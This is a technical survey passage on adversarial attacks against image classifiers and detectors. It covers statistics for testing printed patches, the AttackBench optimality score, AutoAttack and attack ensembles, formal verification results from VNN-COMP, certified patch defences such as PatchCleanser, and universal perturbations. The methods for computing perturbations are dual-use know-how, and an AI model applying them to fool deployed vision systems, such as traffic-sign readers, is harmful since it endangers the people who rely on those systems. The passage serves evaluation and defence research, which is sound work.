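*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviews 94 attacks and calls for standardised benchmarks and evaluation criteria. The problems in the tests above suggest what those criteria should include.

A tester should also photograph the object with no perturbation, and with a random pattern of the same size, under the same conditions as the attack. The tester should report failed attacks too, because a reader who sees only the successes will overestimate the threat. Bagley and colleagues ran physical tests against detectors that they hadn't used to compute their patches, but left out the results because they "were not good enough to be reported".

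Results should appear separately for each range of distance, angle and light, with the number of photographs in each. The table for the seven printed patches separates the results this way but omits the number of photographs, so a reader can't tell how much to trust each row.

Some test conditions should be ones that the attacker didn't use to compute the perturbation. If the cat picture perturbed for five fixed magnifications were tested only at those five, it would get a perfect score despite failing at magnifications in between. Hingun and colleagues divide the signs of each class into one set for computing the patch and another for testing it. New days, cameras and objects make a harder test than new photographs from the same session.

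Finally, a success rate needs a measure of uncertainty. For $n$ independent trials with an observed success rate $\hat p$, the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The printed turtle attack succeeded in 82 of 100 photographs. In the 95 per cent Wilson interval for this success rate, the numerator is $0.82+0.019\pm0.078$ and the denominator is 1.038, so the interval runs from about 73 to 88 per cent.

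The Wilson interval is also sensible for small samples. For six successes in six trials, as with the six prints of Xu and colleagues, it runs from 61 to 100 per cent, whereas the textbook formula $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ gives an interval of zero width at 100 per cent. For the 7 successes in 9 steeply angled photographs from APRICOT, the Wilson interval runs from 45 to 94 per cent.

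All these intervals assume that the trials are independent, but photographs of one object are not. They share the object, the print and usually the camera and room, so whatever makes the attack work in one photograph is likely to help in the next. In the same study, the attack succeeded in 59 of 100 photographs of a baseball. If these were pooled with the turtle's and all 200 photographs were treated as independent, the interval for the combined rate would run from 64 to 76 per cent, which contains neither object's own rate.

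A standard correction estimates the effective number of independent trials by dividing the number of photographs by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of photographs per object and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same object. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten photographs of each of ten objects carry as much information about objects in general as 18 independent trials, and a success rate of 82 per cent has a confidence interval from about 59 to 93 per cent. A hundred photographs of a single object count for only about two trials, and even that is optimistic, because $\rho$ can't be estimated from one object.

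Yuan and Zhang found that a patch's success rate can differ greatly even between objects of the same kind. They computed a patch for an object in one scene, such as a book, and tested it on objects of the same kind in other scenes, where it caused the intended error hardly more often than no patch at all. Taking more photographs of the first book would have given a more precise success rate for that book, but would not have shown that the patch fails on other books.

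## How close is a perturbation to the best possible one?

A thousand photographs of a printed patch would give a precise success rate for that patch, but they wouldn't show whether a different pattern of the same size could do better. That would require knowing the best possible perturbation, which nobody knows for a large network. Researchers can only try to find upper and lower bounds on its success rate.

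A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that works. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better attack might have succeeded within the same budget. Running more attacks can lower the upper bound but can't show that it has reached the optimum. A lower bound requires a proof that no smaller perturbation works.

Success rate and median distance, the usual scores for attacks, are poor measures of how far an attack is from the optimum. Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest changes known to fool it have sizes 1, 2 and 3. A new attack needs changes of 1, 2.5 and 4. At a budget of 2.5, the new attack and the best known perturbations both succeed on two of the three images. At a budget of 3, the new attack still succeeds on two, but the best known perturbations succeed on all three. The median distances do differ, at 2.5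 for the new attack and 2 for the best known perturbations, but the new attack's median would still be 2.5 if it had needed a change of 40 on the third image.

Cinà and colleagues add that neither number measures whether an attack keeps succeeding as the budget grows. Failure at an unlimited budget is one warning sign of a broken attack, and a success rate measured at one small budget would miss it.

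### The optimality score

The *AttackBench* benchmark allows every attack 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward and each backward pass through the model as one query. Counting iterations would be less fair, because some attacks use several passes per iteration. A wrapper around the model counts the passes without changing the attack's code. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can finish running but can't improve its result.

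The results form a security evaluation curve $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$, which is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when attack $a$ has a budget of ε. A strong attack makes the curve fall quickly, so the area under it is small. For comparison, Cinà and colleagues construct a reference attack $a^*$ by taking, for each image separately, the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the budget at which the reference has fooled the model on every image, and let $A_a$ be the area under attack $a$'s curve from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. The optimality score is

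$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_{a^*}},$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the model's accuracy without any attack. (The paper's formula has $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ in that place, but its text describes the accuracy on unperturbed images.) An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, and an attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. Averaging over several models gives the global score that determines the ranking.

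For the three images above, $\varepsilon_0$ is 3 and the curves are as follows:

| Budget | Still correct, best known perturbations | Still correct, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Area under the curve | 2 | 2.17 |

The score is $(3-2.17)/(3-2)=0.83$.

The area is the average distance, with any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. For the new attack, that is $(1+2.5+3)/3=2.17$. Once $\varepsilon_0$ is set, the new attack would therefore score 0.83 whether the third image needed a change of 3, 4 or 40.

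One unusually robust image can also raise every attack's score. If the best known change for the third image were 10 instead of 3, the new attack would score 0.97, although it would be just as far from the best on the second image. Scores close to 1 can therefore hide noticeable differences on typical images, and an attack that scores 0.6 is worse than the number suggests.

### Which attacks come closest?

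Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. They express the scores as percentages. On CIFAR-10, the two best attacks for each norm were:

| Norm | First | Score | Second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | FMN | 85.3 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | APGD | 90.9 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9 | APGD | 92.9 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD | 97.6 | APGD | 97.5 |

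PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) adjusts the balance between error and perturbation size as it searches. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. On ImageNet, σ-zero again led for ℓ0 and DDN for ℓ2, while APGD led for ℓ1 with 98.0 and targeted APGD led for ℓ∞ with 99.2. σ-zero's lead is large enough to matter, but a gap of 0.1 points, like the one between the two versions of APGD, is too small to justify choosing one attack over another.

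FGSM takes a single step at each budget it tries, so its score of 62.9 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 is a useful reference for the low end of the scale. One version of DeepFool scored only 46.8, which shows that its perturbations are larger than necessary. It may still be a good quick method, since it stops as soon as the label changes and used only 257 of the 2,000 queries.

The choice of software affected the score as much as the choice of attack. For ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 in its original code and about 26 in ART, a widely used library. APGD needs a fixed perturbation budget, so *AttackBench* runs it at up to ten budgets to find the smallest that works. ART's version starts from five random points at each budget, compared with one in the original, and it ran out of queries before trying the smaller budgets. Its score is therefore partly due to the query limit, and it might do much better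 with more queries.

Using an attack's original code can also give poor results. On ImageNet, the original APGD, with cross-entropy loss, scored 36.2 for ℓ2 and 39.1 for ℓ∞, while the version in the AdvLib library, with the DLR loss, scored 95.9 and 97. A tester who used the original would have concluded that these models were far more robust than they are.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, lists σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently did best. The project's online leaderboard, AttackBench, covers the same 20 attacks and 102 implementations. When someone submits a new attack, the software updates the reference and recalculates every score, so an attack's score can change years after its last run.

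### Combining attacks

No attack in *AttackBench* scored 100 on either dataset, so each missed smaller perturbations that another attack found. Running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image helps to fix this. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with APGD, does this with four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the DLR loss. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the smallest perturbation. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients, which helps against models that mask them. Each attack needs to run only on the images where the earlier ones failed.

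AutoAttack tests a single perturbation budget and doesn't estimate how much it missed. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds ensembles of minimum-norm attacks to compete with it. Each ensemble starts empty. At each step, the method adds either a new attack or more queries for one already chosen, whichever raises the average optimality score most per query. The paper builds the ensembles using 17 models and tests them on 13 others.

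With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles scored at least as high as AutoAttack on all 13 new models for ℓ1, on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞. The comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because the reference consisted of attacks from the same pool as theirs and didn't include AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by joining its results at ten budgets.

Their comparison at AutoAttack's standard budgets doesn't depend on the reference. On one ImageNet model, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, AutoAttack left 20.3 per cent of 1,000 images correctly classified and the ensemble left 15.5 per cent, so AutoAttack missed at least 48 images that could be perturbed successfully. For ℓ∞ the ensembles did slightly worse on average. On another ImageNet model they left 33.1 per cent correct, while AutoAttack left 32.2 per cent. So neither method finds everything the other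 does, even on the norm researchers have studied most.

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets. For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places as the budget changed.

One suggested way to save work relies on the fact that attacks bound the optimum from one side. Suppose a new model already looks less robust after 4,000 queries than an established model does after 12,000. Further queries cannot make the new model look more robust, so a tester can reject it early. The rejection is sound as long as the established model's result stands, but that result is also a one-sided bound, and a stronger attack on the established model could reverse the order.

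The optimality score has the same limitation, because its reference is only the best attack found so far. Suppose the true minimum distances for the three images were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, half the smallest distances found. Measured against these true minimums, the reference attack would score 0.33 instead of 1. This could happen if every attack in the pool followed the same misleading gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that their pool, which contains only gradient attacks, can't faithfully evaluate models that obfuscate their gradients. Scores from different pools also aren't comparable, so an attack that scores 99 in one benchmark may be no better than one that scores 93 in another.

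### Proving that no smaller perturbation exists

The two-pixel classifier from the explanation of PGD is small enough that the smallest ℓ∞ budget sufficient for an error can be bounded from above and below. The classifier's margin is $m=0.15-2u-v+20uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are the changes to the pixels, and it errs when $m$ is negative. PGD found an error at a budget of 0.1, so the smallest sufficient budget is at most 0.1.

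To bound it from below, let each term take its worst value separately. If neither pixel changes by more than ε, then $-2u$ is at least $-2\varepsilon$, $-v$ is at least $-\varepsilon$, and $20uv$ is at least $-20\varepsilon^2$. Hence

$$m\ \ge\ 0.15-3\varepsilon-20\varepsilon^2,$$

which stays positive up to ε = 0.0396. This is a certified bound, since no perturbation below 0.0396 can cause an error, whatever method the attacker uses. The optimum lies somewhere between 0.0396 and 0.1.

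The bound is too low because the three worst values can't occur together. The first two need both changes to be positive, while the third needs them to have opposite signs. Treating the four combinations of signs as separate cases removes part of this conflict. The worst case then stays positive up to ε = 0.05, so the certified bound rises to that value. Splitting the cases further brings the bound arbitrarily close to the true value, 0.065. Verification researchers call this method branch and bound.

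For a network with ReLU units, a solver can find the smallest perturbation exactly. A ReLU leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, $y=\max(0,z)$. Once the solver fixes whether each unit's input is positive or negative, the network is linear and the smallest perturbation is easy to find. The problem is hard because there are so many combinations of signs. Twenty unfixed units have about a million, and large networks have many thousands of units.

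Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill (2017) used Reluplex, a solver that splits cases in this way, to compute provably smallest perturbations for a small network that reads handwritten digits. This let them compare an attack's results with the true optimum instead of with other attacks. Tjeng and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, for which mature commercial solvers exist. If a unit's input $z$ is known to lie between $L<0$ and $U>0$, a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1 describes the unit exactly:

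$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le Ua,\qquad y\le z-L(1-a).$$

With $a=1$ these conditions force $y=z$, and with $a=0$ they force $y=0$. The solver can then minimise the size of the perturbation while requiring a wrong label. Tight bounds $L$ and $U$ help a lot, because a unit whose range excludes zero needs no variable $a$.

### How far do the proofs reach in 2026?

The strongest current tools combine the two ideas by passing bounds through the network layer by layer and splitting cases where the bounds are too loose. The bounds are linear functions instead of the plain intervals of the two-pixel example. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares such tools on hardware of equal cost. In 2025, participants had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final tests (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP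 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools of this type running on graphics processors did best in both 2025 and 2026.

For each image, a tool can prove that no error exists within the budget, produce a perturbation that causes one, or run out of time. Counting these outcomes over a test set gives lower and upper bounds on what the best possible attack could achieve. One entrant ran the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Results for four of the networks follow. The last column is the upper end of the range, which counts both proven and undecided images.

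| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy without attack | Proven robust | Undecided | Accuracy under the best possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |

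In the third row the range is only 1.34 points wide, so the optimum for that network is practically known. All these networks were trained to be easy to verify, which lowers their accuracy. At 8/255, the network in the third row is provably right on barely a third of images, while the best CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested kept about 68 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Nobody has a comparable proof for those models, so 68 per cent is only an upper bound on their accuracy against the best possible perturbations.

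The 2026 competition also gives a sense of scale:

- On VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 cases. They ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole picture.
- On two small vision transformers with two or three layers, at a budget of 1/255, it proved 123 of 200 cases.
- On a much reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector, with pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, it proved 66 of 72.
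- On three networks that recognise traffic signs, with weights restricted to −1 and 1, it found errors in 36 of 45 cases and no tool proved a single sign robust.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, because the size of the perturbation, the type of network and its training matter at least as much. The transformer test also excluded images that a simpler method could easily verify, so its result doesn't describe typical images.

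Proofs can also be unreliable. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but Ladner and colleagues note that this test might not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most images for which they could find an error. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so its perfect result needs independent confirmation. The organisers hope that tools will eventually have to supply proofs that others can check.

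One test shows directly that gradient attacks can miss errors. It uses small networks built with hidden errors that PGD has difficulty finding. In 60 cases, α,β-CROWN found 45 of these errors and a tool called Vibecheck found 39, while five other tools each found between 0 and 14. Because the networks were built for this purpose, the result doesn't measure how often PGD misses errors in ordinary networks.

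### When area replaces the norm

An attacker using a printed patch is limited by the patch's area, its shape, where it can go and which colours the printer can make. The size of the colour change has no separate limit, because each pixel inside the patch can take any printable colour. The limits on a patch don't combine into a single number. A strip of 10 by 40 pixels has the same area as a 20 by 20 square, but the strip may fit on a sign's border where the square doesn't. A small patch in the middle of a sign may be harder for an attacker to justify than a larger one at the edge.

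"The best patch" therefore has a meaning only once these conditions are fixed. One can fix the shape and permitted positions and look for the smallest area that works, or fix the area and look for the highest success rate. Given a pool of patch attacks, the *AttackBench* method would work for the first version, with area on the horizontal axis of the curve. Scionis and colleagues say their framework could include patches, though they haven't added any and would first need to redefine what counts as a query.

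The choice of position makes the search harder for both the attacker and the verifier. A 32 by 32 pixel patch can go in 37,249 places on a 224 by 224 pixel picture, and an attacker who optimises the pattern in one place learns little about the others. A verifier has to rule out an attack in every place, and in each one has to allow every pixel of the patch to range from black to white, which makes layer-by-layer bounds very loose.

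### Bracketing the best patch

Certified patch defences avoid this by changing the model. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of the picture with masks, chosen so that at least one mask completely hides the patch wherever it is. A patch of 2 by 2 pixels has 121 possible positions on a picture of 12 by 12, but 16 masks of 4 by 4 pixels are enough to hide it in any of them.

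The defence first classifies the picture under each mask. If all 16 labels agree, it returns that label. If they don't, it takes each masked picture with a minority label and adds each of the other masks in turn. If one of these pictures keeps its label under every second mask, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

Suppose that the model classifies the picture without a patch correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, which takes 136 tests. Then no patch of that size can change the defence's answer:

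- If all the labels in the first round agree, they are right, because one of the masks hid the patch.
- A wrong minority label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label.
- If the right label is in the minority, it survives on the picture whose first mask hid the patch.

The argument doesn't depend on the pattern, so 136 tests cover every pattern in all 121 positions. *CertMask* (2025) stresses that such certificates hold even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. It also proposes a set of masks for which the computation needed for certification grows only linearly.

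The certificate and an attack together put bounds on what the best possible patches could do. If the defence certifies 60 of 100 photographs and a patch attack leaves 70 correctly classified, the best possible patches would leave between 60 and 70. Patch size can be bounded in the same way for a single photograph. If the certificate holds for square patches of up to 1 per cent of the picture and an attack succeeds with 3 per cent, the smallest successful square covers between 1 and 3 per cent. These bounds apply only to the defended model, and a much smaller patch might succeed against the model without the masks.

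A weaker kind of certificate guarantees that errors caused by a patch will be detected, but doesn't prevent them. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes defences that guarantee an alarm whenever a patch makes the model err on a certified picture. Earlier methods couldn't certify a picture if the model misclassified it, or if its masked versions received different labels. The paper extends certification to such pictures.

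Patch certificates suit physical attacks better than norm-based certificates do. They allow every possible colour inside the patch, so a limited printer, poor light or a noisy camera can only weaken the attack. But they assume that the patch's whole effect stays inside a set area. A shadow or a reflection would break that assumption, as would the light that spilled around the patch from the projector Biton and colleagues used.

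A more common problem is that a patch fills more of the picture as the camera approaches. A patch that fills 2 per cent of the picture from 10 metres fills 8 per cent from 5 metres, so a certificate for 2 per cent no longer covers it. *CertMask* leaves patches of unknown size to future work. A certificate also requires the photograph without the patch, which a deployed system never receives once somebody has stuck the patch on. *MRCert* (2026) works towards certifying pictures that already contain a patch.

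Proofs also exist for camera movement, but only over tiny ranges. In one test in the 2026 competition, tools must determine whether a classifier keeps its label when the camera moves, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The best tools settled 99 of 100 such cases. A car travels a hundredth of a millimetre in about a millionth of a second, so these proofs cover far less movement than a drive past a sign.

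### Three reasons why a physical patch falls short

A printed patch can be worse than the best possible one because the optimisation stopped short of the best pattern, because it sampled too few viewing conditions, or because the simulation differed from reality. Let $R(\delta)$ be the success rate of pattern δ in the real world, $S(\delta)$ its success rate in a simulation of all the intended conditions, and $S_n(\delta)$ its success rate in the $n$ simulated conditions that the attacker sampled. If $\hat\delta$ is the pattern that the attacker found and $\delta^*$ is the best one in reality, the total shortfall splits exactly into three parts:

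$$\begin{aligned}R(\delta^*)-R(\hat\delta)={}&\underbrace{S_n(\delta^*)-S_n(\hat\delta)}_{\text{optimisation}}\\&+\underbrace{[S(\delta^*)-S_n(\delta^*)]+[S_n(\hat\delta)-S(\hat\delta)]}_{\text{sampling}}\\&+\underbrace{[R(\delta^*)-S(\delta^*)]+[S(\hat\delta)-R(\hat\delta)]}_{\text{simulation}}.\end{aligned}$$

The attacker has the pattern $\hat\delta$ and can test it anywhere, so they can measure the brackets that contain only $\hat\delta$, but the other brackets involve $\delta^*$, which nobody has.

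Yuan and Zhang measured the simulation gap by comparing printed patches with reconstructed ones, and found the largest errors beyond 3 metres. Lu, Sibai and Fabry provided an early measurement of the sampling gap in their attack on a face detector. The success rate of their small perturbation fell from 100 per cent on the frames used to compute it to 20 per cent on a new video.

*AttackBench* estimates the optimisation gap for digital perturbations, but for physical ones it is the least well known of the gaps. When a new patch outperforms an earlier one, the difference between them is only a lower bound on how far the earlier patch fell short of the best possible. The superpixel patch of Bagley and colleagues lowered a detector's average precision by 8.69 points more than AdvPatch did, so AdvPatch was at least that far from the best digital result on those pictures. How much further a third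 patch could lower precision is unknown, and some of the difference may come from sampling rather than from the search.

A certificate can put an upper limit on the sum of all three gaps, but it doesn't show how large each one is. If the defence certifies 60 of 100 photographs taken without a patch, the best possible pattern can fool the model in at most 40 of the same views. A printed patch that fools it in 30 is therefore at most 10 percentage points below the best possible success rate.

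Without such a limit, an attacker can miss a better patch even if a simulation perfectly predicts how their own patch will perform. In a small example from Xu and colleagues, with six prints, the perturbation that did worse on the digital files did better in print, fooling the classifier on all six photographs. An attacker choosing between the two on a computer would have rejected it.

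## Does one perturbation work on many images, and how is that measured?

The attacks that *AttackBench* ranks compute a new perturbation for every image. Someone who glues a printed pattern to a wall can't do that, because the pattern stays the same while people and cars move past it. A universal perturbation is one fixed perturbation meant to work on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it by a budget ε and a required fooling rate $r$:

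$$\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\big]\ge r.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the label that the model gives to image $x$, and μ is the distribution from which the images come. The probability is the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes when the attacker adds δ. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that the cutoff $r$ has no natural value. A perturbation that changes 30 per cent of labels is universal if $r$ is 25 per cent but not if $r$ is 50 per cent, so a claim of universality means little without both the fooling rate and $r$.

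### Adding up small steps

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time:

1. Add δ to the next image. If the label has already changed, go on to the following image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra step that changes the label.
3. Add this step to δ and project the result back into the budget.

It makes several passes over the images and stops when the fooling rate on them reaches $r$.

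In an invented example, three images have two pixels each, and $u$ and $v$ are the changes to the first and second pixels. The label of image 1 changes once $u$ reaches 0.06, that of image 2 once $v$ reaches 0.06, and that of image 3 once $v-u$ reaches 0.04. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm may be at most 0.1. Starting from zero, the shortest step that changes the label of image 1 gives $(0.06,\,0)$. The shortest further step for image 2 gives $(0.06,\,0.06)$. For image 3, the shortest step lowers $u$ and raises $v$ by 0.02 each, which gives $(0.04,\,0.08)$.

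This perturbation fools images 2 and 3, but the last step undid the effect on image 1. If $r$ is two-thirds, the algorithm stops here. Otherwise, a second pass ends at $(0.05,\,0.09)$, where image 1 is 0.01 short of an error instead of 0.02. Further passes approach $(0.06,\,0.10)$, which fools all three. Progress isn't always steady, and nobody has proved that the algorithm converges in general.

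Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images and measured fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images. They limited each perturbation to either an ℓ∞ norm of 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, about 4 per cent of the average image's ℓ2 norm.

| Network | ℓ∞, images used to compute δ | ℓ∞, new images | ℓ2, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
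| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The perturbations worked almost as well on new images as on the ones used to compute them. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, one for every two classes, changed the labels of more than 30 per cent of new images. Because there were 50,000 test images, the sampling error in each figure is less than half a percentage point, far smaller than in any of the tests with printed patches, but this precision applies only to pictures like those in ImageNet.

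### Following the average gradient

Running DeepFool on one image after another is slow. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced it with ordinary gradient steps on the average loss over $N$ images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\min\big\{J(x_i+\delta,\,y_i),\;\beta\big\}.$$

Each step takes the gradient over a small batch of images, moves δ along its signs and projects δ back into the budget.

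The loss on each image is capped at β because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation gives a loss of 60 on one image and 0.1 on nine others, while another gives a loss of 3 on all ten. The averages are 6.09 and 3, so maximizing the uncapped average selects the perturbation that fools only one image. With β = 9, the averages become 0.99 and 3, which selects the perturbation that fools all ten. Capping the loss at 9 also gave a stronger attack on a real network, Inception-V3.

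Shafahi and colleagues ran both methods on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, for ten passes and with a budget of 10 levels:

| | InceptionV1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a perturbation | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy, DeepFool steps | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy, gradient steps | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time, DeepFool steps | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, gradient steps | 482 s | 953 s |

The gradient method was about 20 times faster than DeepFool steps on one network and 6 times faster on the other, and its perturbations were much stronger. More passes might let DeepFool steps catch up in strength to some extent, but each pass takes far longer. Normalising the gradient made the attack more effective, as it does for single images. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2 per cent accuracy, plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.56 per cent and sign steps reduced it to 13.79 per cent.

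Later losses did better still. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared six losses under the same settings, again with a budget of 10 levels. The best on average was a loss that makes the logits of the perturbed image as unlike those of the original as possible. It reached a fooling rate of 97.3 per cent on VGG-16, where the 2016 algorithm had reached 78.3 per cent, so the early results were well short of the best possible. An attacker doesn't need the images on which the model was trained. Computing the perturbation on COCO, a separate collection of everyday photographs, lowered the average fooling rate over three networks only from 96.1 to 95.6 per cent.

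Some of the highest scores in that comparison, up to 99.6 per cent, come from generator networks that produce a different perturbation for each image. Weng and colleagues count these as universal because the generator stays fixed. That may be convenient for an attacker with access to the digital image, but an attacker could not print one of these perturbations and reuse it across images.

### What universality costs

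A universal perturbation can't do better than perturbations made for each image separately. If $s_i(\delta)$ is 1 when δ fools image $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, then under the same budget

$$\max_\delta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i(\delta)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_\delta\,s_i(\delta).$$

On the right, each image gets its own best perturbation. On the left, all the images have to share one.

With the budget for the three two-pixel images lowered to 0.08, the perturbation $(0.08,\,0.08)$ fools images 1 and 2, and $(0.04,\,0.08)$ fools images 2 and 3. An attacker can therefore fool all three images (100 per cent) by choosing a perturbation for each, but at most two (67 per cent) with a single shared perturbation. Fooling image 1 requires $u$ to be at least 0.06, so $v$ can exceed $u$ by no more than 0.02, which is too little to fool image 3. A shared perturbation needs a budget of 0.10 to fool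 all three, while separate ones need only 0.06. A perturbation that has to work from many viewpoints must be larger for the same reason.

On real networks, universal perturbations are much larger than those made for a single image. On GoogLeNet, the universal perturbation was about 20 times as large in ℓ2 norm as DeepFool's average perturbation for a single image, and it still failed to fool the network on 18 per cent of the images. Shafahi and colleagues note that tests on ImageNet typically let a universal perturbation change each pixel by up to 10 levels, while changes of 2 levels often do considerable damage when tailored to each image.

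With a large budget, both universal and per-image perturbations fool an ordinary network, but a network can be trained to resist universal perturbations and still be fooled by per-image ones. Shafahi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network while continually updating one shared perturbation against it. The strongest universal perturbation they could then find, with a budget of 8 levels, left its accuracy at 91.8 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for an ordinary network. When they ran PGD on each image separately, their network's accuracy fell to 17.21 per cent.

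### Why images share directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs an ℓ2 length of about 20,000 to fool a classifier on a typical ImageNet image. Their universal perturbations had a tenth of that length. If the smallest perturbation that causes an error pointed in an unrelated direction for every image, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise with the same effect, so these directions must have something in common.

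"Universal adversarial perturbations" examines whether the perturbations for different images have directions in common. It computes the smallest perturbation that fools CaffeNet on each of many images, scales them all to the same length and makes them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular vectors are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the collection each accounts for. That amount falls off much faster for the real perturbations than for random columns, so a few directions account for most of the collection.

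They then picked a random perturbation of length 2,000 using only the first 100 of these directions, out of more than 150,000. It changed the labels of nearly 38 per cent of images not used to find the directions. An unrestricted random perturbation of the same length changed 10 per cent, and the algorithm's perturbation changed 85 per cent. This suggests that images do share these directions, but that choosing well among them also matters.

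Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for such directions inside the network. For a small perturbation, the output of a layer changes by about $J_i\delta$, where the Jacobian $J_i$ is the table of slopes of every output of that layer with respect to every input value, for image $i$. They chose δ to disturb the layer as much as possible over a batch of images:

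$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty=\varepsilon}\;\sum_i\|J_i\delta\|_q^q,$$

with $q=10$ in most of their tests. The solution is a generalised singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of each other.

Suppose a layer has one output, whose slopes with respect to two pixels are $(3,1)$ for one image and $(3,-1)$ for another. With $q=2$ and an ℓ2 budget of 1, the best separate perturbations would each change the output by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The best shared perturbation is $(1,0)$, which changes the output by 3 for both images. It is nearly as effective because both images have the same steep slope for the first pixel, and only the smaller slope for the second pixel differs in sign.

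Khrulkov and Oseledets used only 64 images to reach fooling rates of 60 per cent on VGG-19, 52 per cent on VGG-16 and 44 per cent on ResNet50, measured on 50,000 images. On VGG-19, 16 images gave 56 per cent. Layers near the input seemed to give the strongest perturbations, some of which looked like a mesh of edges.

Convolution may help explain such patterns. An image classifier's first layer usually slides the same small filter over the whole picture. If one ignores the picture's borders, the singular vectors of that operation are the waves used in Fourier analysis, which appear in a picture as regular stripes with a single spacing and direction. Because the filter is linear, the stripes add the same amount to its output whatever the picture shows. This argument is exact only for the first layer, before any non-linear step, so it can't fully explain what happens in deeper layers.

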